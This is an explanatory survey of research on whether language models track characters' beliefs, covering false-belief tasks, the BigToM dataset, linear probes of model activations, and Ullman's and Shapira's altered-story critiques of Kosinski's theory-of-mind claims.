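# Belief representations inside language models and their failures on altered theory-of-mind tests

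## False-belief stories and how a model's activations are read

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to people and to reason from them. Psychologists study it in children with false-belief tasks, short stories in which a character's belief differs from the facts, followed by a question about what the character thinks or will do. Researchers now give the same kind of story to large language models, which are programs trained to predict the next piece of a text. Some results suggest that a model's answers understate its ability to track beliefs, while others suggest that they overstate it. A model can answer wrongly even when the right belief can be read from its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text). When Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) tested Mistral-7B, a small open model, it answered only a third of their false-belief questions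 correctly, yet a simple classifier trained on the activations of one small component got the character's belief right in about three false-belief cases out of four. A model that passes a standard story can also fail a slightly changed one. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, took a story about a mislabelled bag of popcorn, which GPT-3.5 had answered correctly, and made the bag transparent. The model still put a 95% probability on the character believing the label.

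### The false-belief task

The character's belief has to be false because if it matched the facts, anyone could answer correctly by reporting the facts, and we couldn't tell from the answer whether they had considered the character at all.

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the false-belief task in 1983 to find the age at which children come to understand other people's beliefs (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). Psychologists call their design unexpected transfer. In its best-known version, from a 1985 paper by Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith, Sally puts a marble in a basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally will look in the basket when she comes back, because she doesn't know the marble was moved. Children develop this understanding between about four and six years old.

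Perner, Susan Leekam and Wimmer devised the other classic design, unexpected contents. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) uses a version in which a bag holds popcorn but is labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before, reads the label and doesn't look inside. The right answer is that Sam believes the bag holds chocolate.

A right answer here is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model could pass every false-belief story by assuming that the character is always mistaken. The story also mentions Sam and the label together, so a model might complete any sentence about Sam's belief with the word on the label. The remedy is a true-belief control, which is nearly the same story with the cause of the mistake removed. Kosinski wrote three for each task. In the first, Sam opens the bag and looks inside before she reads the label. In the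 second, the label is correct. In the third, a cousin phones to tell her about the popcorn and she believes it. The right answer in all three is popcorn. Kosinski also made reversed copies with popcorn and chocolate swapped, and asked about the bag's real contents as well as Sam's belief. A task counted as solved only if the model completed all 16 prompts correctly.

According to Ullman, an earlier version of Kosinski's study had put the best models level with nine-year-olds. After Kosinski made the test stricter by revising the tasks and adding the controls, models of the same generation solved 20% of the 40 tasks. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%, about the same as six-year-olds.

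The transparent-bag story is similar to these controls. It is an altered story, meaning a false-belief story with a small edit that changes the right answer. The reader has to infer that Sam sees the popcorn through the bag, whereas in Kosinski's open-bag story she explicitly looks inside.

### BigToM and the story of Noor

Forty tasks are too few to train a classifier on, so Zhu and colleagues used BigToM, a much larger set of stories from *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023). Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues built BigToM from a causal template, an outline of how a belief comes about and what it leads to. The template has slots for a context, what the character wants, what she perceives at the start, what she believes as a result, an event that changes the situation, whether she perceives that event, and what she does next. GPT-4 filled each slot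 with a sentence, and the researchers then combined selected sentences into stories.

The running example concerns Noor, a barista making a cappuccino for a customer who asked for oat milk. She fills a pitcher with oat milk, but while she is busy, a coworker who didn't hear the order swaps it for almond milk. In the final sentence, Noor either sees the swap or does not. If she sees it, she has the true belief that the pitcher holds almond milk, and if she doesn't, she has the false belief that it still holds oat milk. The rest of the story is identical in both versions, so any difference in a model's responses must come from that sentence.

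Other conditions state Noor's initial belief outright or leave it out, and some replace the swap with an irrelevant event, such as a musician starting to play. Gandhi and colleagues combined 200 filled templates with 25 conditions to make 5,000 test items. They estimate that about 3% contain commonsense errors.

BigToM has three main tasks, each with two answer options.

*Forward belief* asks what Noor believes, given what she saw. In probability notation the model has to work out P(belief | percept).

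*Forward action* asks what she will do. A Noor who missed the swap will presumably go ahead and use the pitcher. The question never mentions her belief, so the model must get to the action by way of it:

P(action | percept, desire) = Σ P(action | desire, belief) × P(belief | percept), summed over the possible beliefs.

*Backward belief* stories give the character's next action instead of saying whether she saw the event. In one item, an octopus opens the oyster that a pearl diver named Mei has picked out, the oyster is empty, and the octopus swims off. Mei then dives down to collect the oyster. Her dive is evidence that she still believes it contains a pearl and that she didn't see the octopus. People find this hard too. Gandhi and colleagues' human participants were right 82% of the time on the true-belief versions and 72% on the false-belief ones.

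Researchers report three scores for each task. TB is accuracy on true-belief versions, FB is accuracy on false-belief versions, and Both is the share of stories for which the model gets both versions right. Gandhi and colleagues credit a false-belief answer only if the model also passes the true-belief version, since a model that missed the swap would answer "oat milk" and be right by accident. The table compares Gandhi and colleagues' results for GPT-4 with Zhu and colleagues' results for Mistral-7B, with the initial belief unstated and no worked example in the prompt.

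| Task | GPT-4: TB | FB | Both | Mistral-7B: TB | FB | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward belief | 99% | 98% | 97% | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Forward action | 98% | 81% | 79% | 92% | 30% | 26% |
| Backward belief | 86% | 53% | 40% | 91% | 22% | 16% |

Guessing would give 50% on TB, 50% on FB and 25% on Both, so Mistral-7B's 33% on FB is worse than guessing. The two versions of a story have opposite right answers, so a model that ignores whether Noor saw the swap, and answers the same way both times, gets exactly one of them right. On forward belief, Mistral-7B got only the true-belief version right in 95 − 31 = 64% of stories, and only the false-belief version right in 33 − 31 = 2%. Leaving aside replies that the grading program could not parse, the model gave the same answer to both versions in about two thirds of the stories, and that answer nearly always matched the facts.

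Frontier models match people on many theory-of-mind tests, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). But reading activations requires access to a model's internals, so much of the evidence on belief representations comes from smaller open models like Mistral-7B.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The transformer then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers.

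Each layer adds something to the vector at each position. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), whose *PatchLens* tool shows non-experts the inside of a model, describe the result as the model's running state for that token, and researchers call it the residual stream. Two kinds of component add to it: attention heads, which fetch information from other positions in the text, and a small feed-forward network, which then processes each position separately. Every layer has many heads working in parallel. Llama-2-70B, a larger open model, has 64 in each of its 80 layers, or 5,120 in all. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

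Through attention, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. In the Noor story, the vectors at the words about the swap can't contain information about whether she saw it, because that sentence comes later. Only the last token can draw on the whole text, and researchers usually look for a belief there.

### Training a linear probe

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a label from a model's activations. Zhu and colleagues attached a statement to each story, either "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" or "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", and fed the combined text to the model without any question or instruction. They recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2025), Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues instead recorded the residual stream at each layer, because it combines the outputs of the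 attention heads and feed-forward networks.

Each text then needs one of two labels. Protagonist belief is whether the story's main character believes the statement, and oracle belief is whether someone who knows all the facts would believe it.

| Noor and the swap | Statement: the pitcher contains… | Protagonist belief | Oracle belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| sees it | almond milk | true | true |
| sees it | oat milk | false | false |
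| does not see it | almond milk | false | true |
| does not see it | oat milk | true | false |

The protagonist labels are harder to predict than the oracle labels. In this story, the oracle column depends only on the statement, because the pitcher contains almond milk whether or not anyone was watching. The protagonist column depends on both the statement and whether Noor saw the swap. It matches the oracle column if she did and is the opposite if she didn't. A weighted sum of those two facts can classify at most three of the four rows correctly, so if a linear probe reads Noor's belief without error, the model must already have done some of the work of combining them.

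The next step is to fit the classifier. Write **x** for the activations recorded from one head on one text. The probe multiplies each number in **x** by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant *b*, and squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

ŷ = σ(**w** · **x** + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

This is logistic regression. Training adjusts the weights **w** and the constant *b* until the probabilities ŷ agree as closely as possible with the true labels *y*, which are 1 for true and 0 for false. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the *N* training texts:

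L = −(1/*N*) Σ [*y* log ŷ + (1 − *y*) log(1 − ŷ)].

The probe is linear because its classification depends only on which side of a flat boundary **x** falls. Moving the activations in the direction of the weight vector **w** increases the probe's confidence that the statement is true.

Finally, the researchers test the probe on stories that were not used to train it. Without this step a high score would mean little, because the larger probes have thousands of adjustable numbers (up to 16,385 in Bortoletto and colleagues' experiments) and could memorise their training examples. Zhu and colleagues trained a separate probe for every head. With so many probes, some could score well by chance, so they retrained the probes on 100 random splits of the data and averaged the results for the best heads. Bortoletto and colleagues also trained probes on randomly shuffled labels. Those probes scored no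 better than chance, as expected when there is no real pattern to learn.

### Reading is not the same as using

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the character's belief, but not that the model uses it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a model's activations on "The Colosseum is in" hold many facts at once, including that the sentence is in English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the statement concerns a location. A classifier can detect a fact in the activations even if that fact doesn't affect a particular answer. The experimenters fit the probe's weights to labels they supply, and nothing guarantees that any later layer uses the direction the probe found. A belief might form in a middle layer, where a probe can detect it, and have no effect on what the model writes. That would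 explain a model whose activations separate the two Noor stories but whose answers mostly do not.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their probing experiments leave it unclear whether the belief representations contribute to the model's social reasoning, and they then change the activations. There are two common ways to do that.

Steering means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs, to see whether its answers change. In some experiments, Zhu and colleagues used the weights **w** of a probe as the direction, while Bortoletto and colleagues used the average difference between activations on right and wrong completions of the same stories.

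Activation patching means replacing some of a model's activations on one text with those from a run on another, to find which activations carry the information that determines the answer. In Lincroft and colleagues' example, a model completes a sentence about the Colosseum's location with "Rome", but switches to "Paris" when a single activation is replaced with one from a run on the same sentence about the Eiffel Tower.

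## The view that readable beliefs show an ability the answers hide

Some researchers take the probe results as evidence that language models have at least part of a theory of mind, even when their answers suggest otherwise. On this view, if a model's activations separate the two Noor stories according to what she believes, the model has already worked out her belief, and a wrong answer comes from a later step. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim. In *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, they probed models that take video as well as text, and they count attention heads that distinguish between perspectives as evidence of theory-of-mind capabilities. Zhu and colleagues are more careful, writing that if the representations exist, models "potentially" have the ability to recognise other people's mental states.

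### The gap in Mistral-7B

Mistral-7B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, so Zhu and colleagues trained 1,024 probes for the oracle belief and another 1,024 for the protagonist belief. Many heads outside the first few layers gave accurate oracle probes, and the best probe averaged 97.8% accuracy over the 100 random splits of the data. For the protagonist belief, probes on most heads did no better than guessing, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers passed 80% accuracy on held-out stories.

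Averaged over the splits, the figure for the best protagonist head is slightly lower, at 78.3% (80.7% on true-belief stories and 76.2% on false-belief stories). The ten best heads were all in the same layer, about a third of the way through the model.

A probe on a single head was less accurate than the model's own answers when Noor saw the swap (81% against 95%), but more than twice as accurate when she didn't (76% against 33%). In nearly all its errors, the model gives the facts instead of Noor's belief, while the probe makes about as many errors on one version as on the other. If the probe had merely picked up the answer the model was about to give, its errors would also favour the facts.

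The probe's 78% accuracy is well above the 50% expected from guessing, but a stricter benchmark is 75%. That is the most a linear probe could reach if it could draw only on two separate facts, which milk the statement names and whether Noor saw the swap. Zhu and colleagues tested their ten best heads against this benchmark, and all ten beat it, even after a correction for testing several heads at once. However, they beat it by only 1.5 to 3.3 percentage points. The evidence that the model has combined the two facts is therefore statistically solid, but the effect is rather small.

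Zhu and colleagues also trained probes to predict both beliefs together, choosing among four labels: true for both, false for both, true for only the first, or true for only the second. The best head reached 79%, compared with 25% for guessing. This is weaker evidence of a hidden ability than the results for each belief alone. Each label matches exactly one combination of statement and story, so a linear probe can tell the four combinations apart using the two facts separately, even if the model hasn't combined them.

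### Larger and fine-tuned models

Zhu and colleagues probed two models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. Both were fine-tuned and about the same size, so the results couldn't show whether belief representations depend on a model's size or on its fine-tuning. Bortoletto and colleagues varied both by probing 12 models from two families, Pythia (70 million to 12 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training) and Llama-2 (7 to 70 billion). Some were base models, which learn only to predict text. The others were then fine-tuned on instructions and, for the Llama-2 "chat" versions, on human feedback.

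The oracle belief was easy to read in every model, and it was generally already readable in the first layers. Even the 70-million-parameter Pythia, about a hundredth the size of Mistral-7B, reached 95% accuracy.

The protagonist's belief was harder to decode. In most models, probe accuracy was low in the early layers and rose in the middle ones. It reached about 80% in Llama-2-13B but only about 60% in Pythia-12B, a difference that Bortoletto and colleagues attribute to training data, since Llama-2 was trained on nearly seven times as many tokens. Among the base models, accuracy grew with the logarithm of size, so each doubling added roughly the same number of points. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), which intervenes on activations instead of probing them, reports a similar dependence on size in the models' answers. Three models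 with 7 billion parameters could reliably give the colour an onlooker thinks a cup is, while three with 3 billion could not.

Fine-tuning raised probe accuracy by up to 29 points in Llama-2-7B and up to 26 in Pythia-6.9B, enough for the fine-tuned 7B Llama to outperform the 13B base model. At 70B the gain was marginal.

In the smaller models, fine-tuning sharply raised probe accuracy, which is a problem for the view that the ability was there all along. If fine-tuning only taught a model to express beliefs it already represented, its answers would improve but probe accuracy would stay the same. The rise suggests that the base versions lacked something in their activations too, or at least held it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

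Bortoletto and colleagues also scored the models' own answers, by comparing the probabilities that a model gives to the possible answers.

| Model | Forward belief: TB | FB | Both | Forward action: TB | FB | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 44% | 44% | 44% | 44% | 44% | 44% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 56% | 56% | 55% | 69% | 55% | 37% |
| Llama-2-13B | 52% | 44% | 35% | 59% | 50% | 37% |
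| Llama-2-13B-chat | 84% | 56% | 47% | 78% | 51% | 38% |
| Llama-2-70B | 90% | 87% | 78% | 93% | 52% | 48% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 69% | 75% | 56% | 86% | 56% | 52% |

The base 13B model also shows the gap seen in Mistral-7B. A probe identifies the protagonist's belief correctly about 80% of the time, but the model's answers are close to chance.

The two 70B models offer better support. At that size, fine-tuning hardly changed how well a probe could read the protagonist's belief, but the share of forward-belief stories for which the model answered both versions correctly fell from 78% to 56%. One would expect this if answering well takes something more than representing the belief.

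A gap appears even in the model's answers, without a probe. The base 70B model correctly answered 87% of false-belief questions about what the character believes and 52% of those about what she will do. Someone who asked only about actions would have concluded that the model couldn't follow her belief at all. Still, predicting what a person will do from what she believes is part of theory of mind as psychologists define it, so the model's failure on the action questions is substantive.

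In the first row of the table, Llama-2-7B got both versions right in 44% of stories and both wrong in the rest, on every task. This is odd because a model that ignored what the character saw should get exactly one version of each story right. A model that always picked the same option letter would produce this pattern if the right answer had the same letter in both versions. Whatever the cause, we can probably learn little about beliefs from these scores.

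### Video models and newer models

Li, Liu and colleagues applied the method to models that take video as input. Their dataset, GridToM, has 1,296 short videos with accompanying text, in which two agents move between three rooms on a small grid. The plot is an unexpected transfer, and a closed door blocks an agent's view. The researchers trained a probe on each attention head of LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL. In LLaVA-Next-Video, probes on many heads, from the middle layers to the last, separated correct from incorrect versions of the protagonist's belief. The researchers suggest that the information spreads so widely because the grid world is so simple.

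The experiment differs from the one on Mistral-7B. Some examples labelled incorrect had the wrong perspective and others had the wrong conclusion about the belief, so a probe might score well partly by detecting when the video doesn't fit the text. The result supports the claim that these models represent who could see what, but it is less clear that they represent what the protagonist concluded.

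Researchers have since probed larger and more recent models, though not with false-belief stories. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play games with hidden information, such as a version of poker. They trained linear probes to predict what a player couldn't see, including an opponent's card or strategy, and also asked the models directly. The probes were more accurate than the models' stated guesses in four of five cases. In the fifth, which involved guessing a secret word, the researchers had to use a cruder readout instead of a trained probe.

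To check that the probes weren't doing the inference themselves, Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of linear predictor on the raw game information in the prompt. This predictor did nearly as well as the probe on the opponent's strategy, which is little more than a count of past moves, but stayed near chance on quantities that take real calculation, such as the opponent's type. The activations therefore contained the results of some reasoning by the model.

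In repeated two-player games, if the model had chosen the best move given the strategy that the probe decoded, it would have earned more than it did in about 95% of games.

However, the probes recovered hidden facts about a game, which are more like an oracle belief than a character's mistake. The probes were also less accurate when the models had to combine inferences. With the larger models, they identified the opponent's type more than 75% of the time when one inference was enough, but less than 65% of the time when it took two. A false-belief story also requires at least two inferences, one about what happened and one about whether the character knows.

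Results from ordinary conversation give the view little support so far. Li, Shi and Deng (2026), in *CoSToM*, took activations from Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B as they processed negotiation dialogues, inserted them into a second copy of the same model, and asked that copy what each speaker believed. Accuracy peaked at 25 to 28%, against a baseline of 20 to 27%. The peaks were mostly in the earliest layers, where the activations are still close to the words of the dialogue, so the second copy may have been doing much of the inference. On a set of persuasion dialogues, belief accuracy was below the baseline at every layer.

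### Competence and performance

The usual argument for trusting a model's activations over its answers starts from the distinction between competence and performance, which the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define both terms without presupposing a human mind. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard for success on a task. Competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. For example, a student can perform well without competence by cheating, while one who knows the material can panic and perform badly.

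The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should respect this distinction. *Agentic Large Language Models*, which reports his argument, gives the example of a child who fails a false-belief test because she doesn't understand the question's wording. Her failure doesn't show that she is unable to understand what other people believe.

Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers apply the distinction to language models almost entirely in one direction. Researchers discount a model's successes, which might come from memorised text, but take its failures at face value. Millière and Rathkopf call this second habit auxiliary oversight, the assumption that failing a test of an ability always means lacking it.

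They describe several ways in which a competent model can fail. One is an auxiliary demand, something a task requires besides the ability it is meant to test. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model is sensitive to grammar. She can ask it which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or she can compare the probabilities it assigns to them. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank did both, and comparing probabilities often gave better results. To answer the question, a model must judge grammar explicitly, which it can be unable to do even when its predictions follow the grammar.

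Some of Mistral-7B's errors on BigToM fit this view. In one story, a power cut turns off a projector and Cheng, a teacher, doesn't notice. The model correctly wrote that Cheng believes the projector is ready to use, but put the other option's letter in front of it. Zhu and colleagues counted the answer as wrong. They print at least two more errors of this kind, about a chef with crushed tomatoes and a fisherman whose fish have moved away. Matching a belief to a letter isn't part of theory of mind, so these answers clearly understate the model's ability.

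Other errors are harder to excuse. In another story, a baker named Isabela picks up a bag of flour, thinking it is powdered sugar, but the model wrote that she believes it is flour. Most of Mistral-7B's wrong answers match the facts in this way. Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as auxiliary only if it is conceptually independent of the ability in question. Setting aside what one knows to be true, which the false-belief task was designed to test, is not independent of attributing a false belief.

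A defender of the view can appeal to interference, another of Millière and Rathkopf's explanations. They cite small transformers trained to do modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. A network could already contain a general method for the task and still give wrong answers because sums it had memorised earlier interfered. Similarly, Mistral-7B might work out Isabela's belief, only for a much stronger signal about what is really in the bag to override it. The probe accuracies fit this idea, with nearly 98% for the best oracle head and 78% for the best protagonist head. Zhu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for some of their steering results.

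Millière and Rathkopf's last explanation is a limit on computation. A transformer that has to answer at once can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence. Writing out their reasoning first lets many models solve problems they would otherwise fail.

The same reasoning applies to altered stories. Keller and Eisenmann report that many errors on these stories come from gaps in a model's knowledge of the world, such as not knowing that people can see what is inside a transparent bag, rather than from a failure to represent beliefs. If they are right, a model could fail Ullman's stories and still be able to track beliefs.

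These arguments show only that we can't conclude from a model's failure that it lacks the ability, not that it has the ability. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) similarly argues that when models do better with outside support, such as an added memory, the difference in scores doesn't reveal which explanation is correct. On this view, the positive evidence comes from the probes. Millière and Rathkopf write that a model that looks up memorised sums in a giant table is not competent at addition, because it can't handle new cases. By the same standard, to count as evidence of the ability, a belief representation would have to work well beyond the kind of story on which researchers trained the probe.

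### The infant precedent

Psychologists have also found children whose gaze suggests the right answer when their spoken answer is wrong. Wendy Clements and Josef Perner reported in 1994 that many three-year-olds who answered a false-belief question wrongly had looked towards the place where the character would search. In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon showed 15-month-old infants an actor who hid a toy in one of two boxes. The toy then changed places, sometimes without her seeing it. The infants looked longer when she reached for a box that didn't match her belief, as though they had expected her to act on it. Children don't pass the standard test until about three years after that age.

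In 2010, Baillargeon, Rose Scott and Zijing He attributed the delay to the demands of answering a question. To answer, a child has to represent the character's belief, select a response, and hold back the response that matches what she herself knows. Looking requires only the first of these. The interference explanation of Mistral-7B's errors has the same form.

The infant findings have not held up well, though. In 2005, Perner and Ted Ruffman offered a simpler explanation, that infants may have learned that people look for things where they last saw them. That rule predicts the same looking times without any notion of belief. In 2018, Louisa Kulke and colleagues repeated four well-known experiments that infer belief tracking from where people look in anticipation of an action. Only one replicated reliably, and it stopped replicating once they removed confounds from the design. Results on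 the four tests didn't correlate with one another, although psychologists had used all of them to measure the same ability. These failures don't bear directly on Onishi and Baillargeon's experiment, which measured how long infants looked rather than where, but attempts to repeat studies of that kind have also had mixed results.

Probes have one advantage over the looking tests, which is that their results were similar on a very different set of stories. Zhu and colleagues repeated their probing on ToMi, an older set in which characters enter and leave rooms while others move objects around. The attention heads that predicted beliefs well on BigToM also tended to do so on ToMi, with a correlation of 0.86 across heads. Perner and Ruffman's worry still applies, however. In both sets of stories, the character's belief depends on whether she witnessed a change, so heads that encoded only whether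 she witnessed it and what the statement says could also score well on both.

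## The view that failures on small changes refute theory of mind

Perner and Ruffman's doubt about infants applies to language models too. A model might pass standard false-belief stories by following a simple rule, such as that people expect things to be where they left them, and a small change to the story would then expose the rule. In 2023, Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, tested GPT-3.5 on stories with such changes and concluded that it probably had nothing like a theory of mind. The models in this dispute date from 2018 to 2024. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) reports that newer models that reason before they answer do better on altered stories.

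### Kosinski's claim

The critics were responding to the first version of Kosinski's study, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), which gave 40 false-belief tasks to successive GPT-3 models. The May 2020 model solved about 40% of them, which Kosinski compared to the performance of children aged three and a half. The January 2022 model solved 70%, about the level of six-year-olds. In this version of the study, each task consisted only of a false-belief story and its reversed copy.

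The version published in 2024 was much harder to pass. Kosinski tested 11 models, from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and added three true-belief controls to every task. In one of the transfer stories, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. In the first control, John stays in the room while Mark moves the cat. In the second, Mark phones John to tell him about the move. In the third, Mark takes the cat out, plays with it and puts it back in the same basket.

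Kosinski's rule that a model must get all 16 answers right matters a lot, because a model that always reported the facts would get 14 right but solve no tasks. It would miss only the belief questions in the false-belief story and its reversed copy.

The older models' scores fell much further than GPT-4's. The January 2022 version of GPT-3 fell from 70% to 5%. Its November 2022 successor fell from 90% to 60% when Kosinski revised the stories on reviewers' advice, and then to 20% when he added the controls. GPT-4 fell from 95% to 75%, with final scores of 90% on the unexpected-contents tasks and 60% on the transfer tasks.

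Kosinski argues that memory alone is unlikely to explain GPT-4's result. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote the stories from scratch, and an ending memorised from a similar story would be wrong for the controls. He also showed GPT-4 the popcorn story one sentence at a time. After the first sentence, the model predicted that Sam would tell a friend she had found popcorn. Its prediction moved towards chocolate after the sentence about the false label, and became certain after the sentence about her not looking inside. Kosinski treats theory of mind as one possible explanation and lets readers judge for themselves.

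### Ullman's altered stories

Ullman worked from the first version of the study, which lacked the controls added later. He changed two of its stories, the popcorn bag and the cat, in four ways each and tested the altered versions on GPT-3.5, Kosinski's best-performing model at the time. The changes rely on things that young children understand, such as that people know what they can see and often believe what a friend tells them.

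| | Original story | Altered story |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | John, Mark, a cat, a box and a basket are in a room. | John, Mark, a cat, a transparent plastic box and a glass chest are in a room. |
| First event | John puts the cat in the basket and goes to school. | John puts the cat in the chest and goes to school. |
| Second event | Mark moves the cat from the basket to the box and goes to work. | Mark moves the cat from the chest to the box and goes to work. |
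| Ending | John comes back and enters the room. He doesn't know what happened there while he was out. | The same. |
| To complete | "John thinks that the cat is in the…" | The same. |
| Right answer | basket | box |
| GPT-3.5 | basket 98% | chest 94%, box 0% |

John can see the cat through the plastic as soon as he walks in, so he should think it is in the box. GPT-3.5 made the same mistake when the story added that he looks carefully around the room. It also answered wrongly when Ullman kept the containers opaque but had the cat's tail stick out of the box. The wording is a little unfair, though, because the altered story still includes the statement that John doesn't know what happened while he was out, which a reader could take as a hint that he hasn't noticed the cat.

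Ullman used two prompts for each story. The first was directly about the character's belief. The second was about where the character would look for the cat or, in the popcorn stories, what Sam "loves eating", given that she is delighted to have found the bag. The table shows the probability that GPT-3.5 gave to the answer that fits the unaltered story.

| Change | Belief prompt | Second prompt |
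|---|---|---|
| The popcorn bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam can't read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend she trusts tells Sam to ignore the label | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John about the move, and John believes him | 97% | 94% |
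| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

On 15 of the 16 prompts, the model preferred the old answer to the alternative. The exception was the second prompt for the transparent bag, where it gave popcorn a probability of 58%. Ullman initially reported a failure there too, but then found that he had typed two spaces before one of the sentences. With the extra space, the model preferred chocolate, at 53%. The extra space has no bearing on what Sam believes, so this change illustrates how unstable the model's answers were.

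If Sam can't read and can't see into the bag, she has no reason to think it holds either snack. Answering "chocolate" with 98% probability is certainly a mistake, but answering "popcorn" would be one too. The story about Mark is a much clearer test. He put the cat in the box himself, so he knows where it is, and the right answer doesn't depend on knowing anything about glass or plastic. Ullman included this story because a model that had merely learned from many Sally-Anne stories that people look in the wrong place might give the same answer for both men, as GPT-3.5 did.

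This evidence comes from eight altered stories and one model. Ullman mentions trying other variants but doesn't list them all, so his paper gives no failure rate.

### Clever Hans

Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, did measure one. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up subtle hints from its owner. Testing whether such a horse can calculate requires removing the hints. Altering a story similarly removes the usual pattern that a model may rely on.

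They took Kosinski's 40 original stories, added true-belief versions of the unexpected-contents stories, and wrote up to four altered versions of each story, following Ullman's changes. This produced 183 items, 110 about unexpected contents and 73 about transfers. They gave the items to four OpenAI models as multiple-choice questions, after one worked example from a different set of stories.

On the transfer stories, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the standard versions. It scored 83.3% when someone told the character about the move and 68.8% when the question was about the other person in the story. It was never right when the containers were transparent or when the objects were on top of the containers instead of inside them. The older January 2022 version of GPT-3 scored 66.7% with transparent containers, 71.4% with objects on top and 93.8% on questions about the other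 person. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3 on the standard stories but worse on these three alterations.

GPT-4's score of zero is more informative than a score near 50%, which a model would get by guessing between the two places. To be wrong every time, GPT-4 must have been doing something systematic. Most likely, it treated the character as mistaken because the story resembled one in which the character is mistaken.

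GPT-4's errors also go in the opposite direction from Mistral-7B's. Mistral-7B usually reported the facts when it should have reported a false belief. One could defend Mistral-7B by saying that a strong signal about the facts overrode a weaker one about the belief. That defence doesn't work for GPT-4, because the facts are the right answer in a story with a transparent box, so interference from them would have helped.

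The samples are small, however, with 73 transfer items in five categories, an average of about 15 per category. Shapira and colleagues add that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes replied "both" or "none of the above" instead of choosing, which could lower a score for reasons that have little to do with beliefs. They got similar results when they ran the questions again.

One of their examples illustrates the systematic error. Natalie puts a ring in box A. She and Michal are in the same room, and Michal moves the ring to box B. The story omits the usual sentence in which Natalie leaves the room. ChatGPT nevertheless answered that Natalie would look in box A, and explained that she "did not witness" the move. It had answered correctly in the version where Natalie leaves.

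Shapira and colleagues tested models on five other sets of social-reasoning questions, and no model did well on all of them. GPT-4 scored 94% on questions about short scenes with moving shapes. It got every question right for only 27% of the stories that test whether a reader notices a tactless remark, slightly less than the 30% one would get by always giving the most common answer.

### From failures to a conclusion

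The argument from these results to the absence of a theory of mind goes roughly like this.

1. If a theory of mind explains why a model passes the standard stories, the model works out what a character believes from what she has seen and heard.
2. A model that does this should also pass the altered stories, because they mostly change what she has seen or heard.
3. The models fail the altered stories.
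4. So something narrower explains why they pass the standard ones.

Ullman thinks a handful of failures should count heavily, even against a long list of successes. He imagines a machine that correctly answers a hundred multiplication problems like 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 but fails completely on 213 × 261. It would be wrong to average the results and conclude that the machine has mastered over 99% of multiplication, because the failure suggests that it has memorised the small products.

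The reasoning is easier to assess as a comparison between two hypotheses, that the model has a theory of mind (T) and that it follows a narrow rule (R), such as "the character believes the label". By Bayes' theorem,

odds of T over R after the test = odds before × P(answer | T) / P(answer | R).

Both hypotheses predict the same answer on a standard story, so the ratio is close to 1, and even four hundred correct answers barely change the odds. The hypotheses predict different answers on the transparent-bag story. Suppose, for illustration, that a model with a theory of mind would answer "chocolate" 5% of the time and a model with the rule would do so 95% of the time. A single "chocolate" would then divide the odds in favor of theory of mind by 19. So Ullman is right that one well-chosen failure can outweigh many successes.

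The 5% is the weak point, because it is only right if a model with a theory of mind would hardly ever fail for some other reason. Kosinski disputes this. He recalls an intelligence-test question that underprivileged children got wrong because they didn't know what a regatta was. In the same way, he says, GPT-3 may have failed the stories about transparent containers because it didn't understand transparency. If so, it would say "chocolate" about as often with a theory of mind as without one, and its answer would be almost no evidence either way. This is a good reply for the stories about glass and plastic, but it doesn't explain the failure on the story about Mark, who moved the cat himself.

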